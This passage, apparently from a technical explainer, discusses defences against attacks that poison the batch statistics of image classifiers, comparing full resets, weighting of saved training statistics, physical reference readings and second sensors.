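Full resets, such as reloading the original weights every 1,000 steps, limit how much harm can accumulate, but they can't stop an attack that works within a single batch. Plain re-estimation already starts over with each batch, and Wu and colleagues' attack still succeeded against it in every ImageNet trial in which the attacker supplied 20 of the 200 images. In the lamp example, resetting the baseline to zero would make the output jump to 0.95. This would expose the accumulated change but not its cause,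 because a sensor that had aged by the same amount would produce the same jump.

These cases can be told apart with a trusted reference that the attacker can't influence, such as the statistics saved from training. Wu and colleagues weighted the saved statistics 60% and the current batch's 40%, which would reduce the shift in the earlier example from 0.6 to 0.24. Combined with an adversarially trained network, this weighting cut the attack's success on ImageNet to about 20% when the attacker supplied 20 images. The attacker in this test knew the network's weights and saw the whole batch, so the evidence is stronger than for most of the other remedies. Without the saved statistics, the same kind of network still gave the attacker's chosen wrong label more than 70% of the time when the attacker supplied 32 images.

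However, saved statistics describe the old conditions, and giving them more weight means the system corrects less of a shift that no attacker caused. A physical reference can give a current reading. An infrared camera's shutter shows each detector a uniform surface that a lamp outside can't change, and a sealed supply of clean air gives a gas sensor a similar reference. If the running baseline has moved but the reference reading hasn't, the change came from the scene, and the system shouldn't treat it as ageing. An attacker could still act between checks, and the reference needs protection from tampering.

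A second sensor can provide a similar check without interrupting the first. Dust on a lens or ageing in a detector affects only that camera, so a slow change that both cameras record probably comes from the scene. Two identical cameras side by side would respond to the lamp in the same way, so they couldn't distinguish it from sunrise. A thermal camera beside an ordinary one would be harder to fool, because the attacker would have to imitate the sun's warmth as well as its light. The attack studies above test neither a physical reference nor a second sensor, so the value of both checks against an informed attacker is unproven.
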